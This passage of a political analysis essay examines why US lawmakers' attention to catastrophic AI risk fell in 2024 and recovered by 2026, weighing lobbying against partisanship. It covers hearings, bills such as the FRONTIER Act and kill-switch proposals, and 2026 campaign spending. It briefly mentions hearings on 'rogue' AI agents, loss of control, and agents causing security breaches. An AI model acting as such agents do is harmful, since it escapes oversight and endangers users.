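Members of Congress had paid more attention to catastrophic risk than voters had, so their attention could drop more. Some members had already softened their warnings by the time Republicans wrote their platform. Politico reported in May 2024 that a loose campaign by technology companies and their allies was winning lawmakers over. IBM and Meta led the campaign, which also included the chip maker Nvidia, smaller AI companies, Andreessen Horowitz and groups funded by the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They argued that AI was much more a business opportunity than a threat to humanity, and that strict safety rules would give America's lead in AI to China.

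Politico's main examples came from both parties. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said in 2023 that he was "freaked out" by advanced AI and called for regulation. A year later, as co-chair of the House AI task force, he told Politico that fear of frontier models was not enough to write a law, and that he would need to know what specific harm the law was meant to stop. Jay Obernolte, the task force's Republican chair, had spent months talking to IBM and its allies. He called licences for frontier models "the wrong path" and said colleagues had become more realistic about the dangers. He thought those dangers could be serious but did not include an army of evil robots. Senator Todd Young thought people became more comfortable with the government's existing steps as they learned more about the models.

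This account fits the timing better than the partisan one. The warnings softened at least two months before the platform, and a Democrat and a Republican softened theirs together. The Senate moved in a similar direction in the same month. On 15 May, Schumer, Young and their two partners published an AI policy plan that called for at least $32 billion a year for non-defence research and development and left most decisions about safety rules to Senate committees. All four senators were still working across party lines, so partisan conflict probably doesn't explain their caution.

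The evidence that lobbying caused the change is weaker. Lobbyists often spend their time with politicians who already agree with them, and Obernolte already preferred existing agencies to a new regulator. Lieu's request for an example of a specific threat was reasonable, and he could have arrived at it by studying the subject. Politico described what a few lawmakers said after meeting lobbyists, but did not compare them with similar lawmakers whom lobbyists had not met. Fear of deepfakes in the coming election and disappointment with the pace of AI progress could also have drawn attention away from catastrophe in early 2024.

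Lobbying and party politics also overlapped. In May, Andreessen Horowitz was part of the campaign Politico described, which lobbied members of both parties. Its founders endorsed Trump in July, so the firm may have affected attention through both lobbying and partisanship. But the first effect appeared while the lobbying was still aimed at both parties.

Lieu and Obernolte had been sceptical of new laws, but in 2026 Obernolte led the FRONTIER Act with Lori Trahan, and Lieu sponsored the House kill-switch bill. They returned to the subject when the parties were more openly divided over AI than in May 2024, whereas the partisan account predicts that attention falls as division grows.

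### Hearings and bills from 2023 to 2026

Hearings are a more regular record of what officials chose to spend time on. Blumenthal and Hawley led many of the Senate's AI hearings, first on the privacy and technology subcommittee and, from 2025, on a subcommittee that Hawley chaired. The table lists some of their hearings alongside congressional proposals on catastrophic risk.

| Period | Hearings | Proposals |
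|---|---|---|
| 2023 | General rules for AI; biological weapons and loss of control | Blumenthal and Hawley's licensing framework |
| January–June 2024 | Journalism; election deepfakes | A framework for extreme risks, from Mitt Romney and colleagues |
| July–December 2024 | Former OpenAI insiders on safety | A bill based on Romney's framework |
| 2025 | Chatbots and harm to children | Hawley and Blumenthal's bill on testing advanced models |
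| 2026, to early December | "Rogue" AI agents | The FRONTIER Act, kill-switch bills, and the SAFE AI and MONITOR proposals |

In 2023 the subcommittee heard Dario Amodei and Yoshua Bengio testify on severe dangers from AI. In the first half of 2024, before the Republican platform came out, its hearings turned to journalism and deepfakes. It returned to AI safety in September, two months after the platform. If the platform had lowered attention to AI risk, the subcommittee should have turned away from the subject after the platform came out rather than before.

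Romney's proposals help test whether partisanship lowered attention to AI risk, because he was a Republican. In April 2024 he and Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, joined Jack Reed, a Democrat, and Angus King, an independent, to propose federal oversight of the most advanced models, limited to biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. In December, after Trump had won, the four senators and Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, introduced a bill to create a safety review office in the Commerce Department. Romney was about to retire and had often opposed Trump, so he was not typical of his party. But Moran, who was not retiring and did not regularly criticize Trump, still supported the proposal after the election.

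The shift towards children in 2025 fits the partisan account somewhat better, because with Trump in office, a Republican could discuss chatbots and teenagers without challenging him. But lawsuits by bereaved parents were a more direct reason for that hearing. Hawley's attention to children also did not replace his attention to AI risk, since he introduced his bill on loss of control less than two weeks after hearing from one of those parents.

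These examples come mostly from senators who already cared about AI, and sponsoring a bill takes little effort, so the party as a whole may have behaved differently. Magaziner's complaint about Trump's influence on Congress suggests that some Republicans lost interest in 2025, though he was a Democrat describing his opponents. A count of floor speeches, like the one made for climate change, would be a fairer test. Researchers could search the Congressional Record for speeches on catastrophic AI risk from 2023 onwards and calculate their share of each party's speeches. A drop among Republicans after July 2024, with no similar drop among Democrats, would be good evidence for the partisan account. A drop in both parties in spring 2024 would favour lobbying or another explanation.

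By September 2026, attention among officials had recovered. Besides the Republicans who contradicted Trump about the danger, seventeen Democratic senators had asked him to seek an agreement with Xi Jinping to slow AI development, according to Leubsdorf. The parties disagreed about AI more than at any time since 2023. Partisanship may have affected their willingness to pass a law, but it did not keep the subject off their agenda.

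### Whether party conflict raised attention

Political scientists have a well-known reason to expect partisanship to raise attention instead. In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), E. E. Schattschneider compared politics to a fight that draws a crowd. Onlookers usually outnumber the fighters, so the result depends on how many join in and on which side. The side losing in private therefore tries to bring the crowd in, while the winning side tries to keep it out. Political parties widen conflicts because they need many votes. On this theory, an AI policy that experts and companies settle among themselves would get little public attention until a party saw an advantage in fighting over it.

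The 2026 campaign partly fits Schattschneider's argument. Curi (2026) reports in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that the largest AI super PACs, Leading the Future and Public First, spent heavily on nearly 50 races, but their advertisements largely avoided AI. Schattschneider would have expected this from Leading the Future, whose donors mostly had the light regulation they wanted. But he would have expected Public First, which wanted stronger rules, to talk about AI as much as possible. Public First may have avoided the subject simply because few voters ranked AI as their top issue and an advertisement about the cost of living was more likely to work.

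Other groups tried to widen the conflict. Tomorrow Together attacked Republicans' record on AI in Michigan, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania. Guardrails Alliance ran advertisements against candidates of both parties, so a group could draw attention to AI without pitting Republicans against Democrats. Curi described a niche policy debate becoming a wedge issue before the next presidential campaign.

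It is still unclear how much of the increase in attention came from party conflict. Opposition to data centres was already widespread in May 2026, months before Trump called AI risks a "hoax". Companies were building more data centres, workers were more worried about their jobs, and AI agents were causing real security breaches. These events would have attracted attention even without party conflict, and they also gave the parties something to fight about. To separate the effect of party conflict from that of the events themselves, researchers could test whether voters' interest in AI grew faster in districts where candidates campaigned on it than in similar districts where they did not.

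Schattschneider also thought that one conflict could draw attention away from another, because people cannot fight about everything at once. This may be the more serious danger for AI safety. Trump called people who objected to data centres "backwards" and called predictions of human extinction a hoax. His opponents could therefore answer him on both subjects, but most found it easier to talk about data centres. Total attention to AI can thus rise while the share that goes to catastrophic risk falls.

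Abdul El-Sayed's campaign in Michigan suggests that this is not inevitable. He called AI the most important issue of the election and tied it to jobs and affordability, but he also wanted a ban on superintelligence. Voters who supported him because they feared for their jobs have elected a senator who also wants to prevent the more distant danger of superintelligence.
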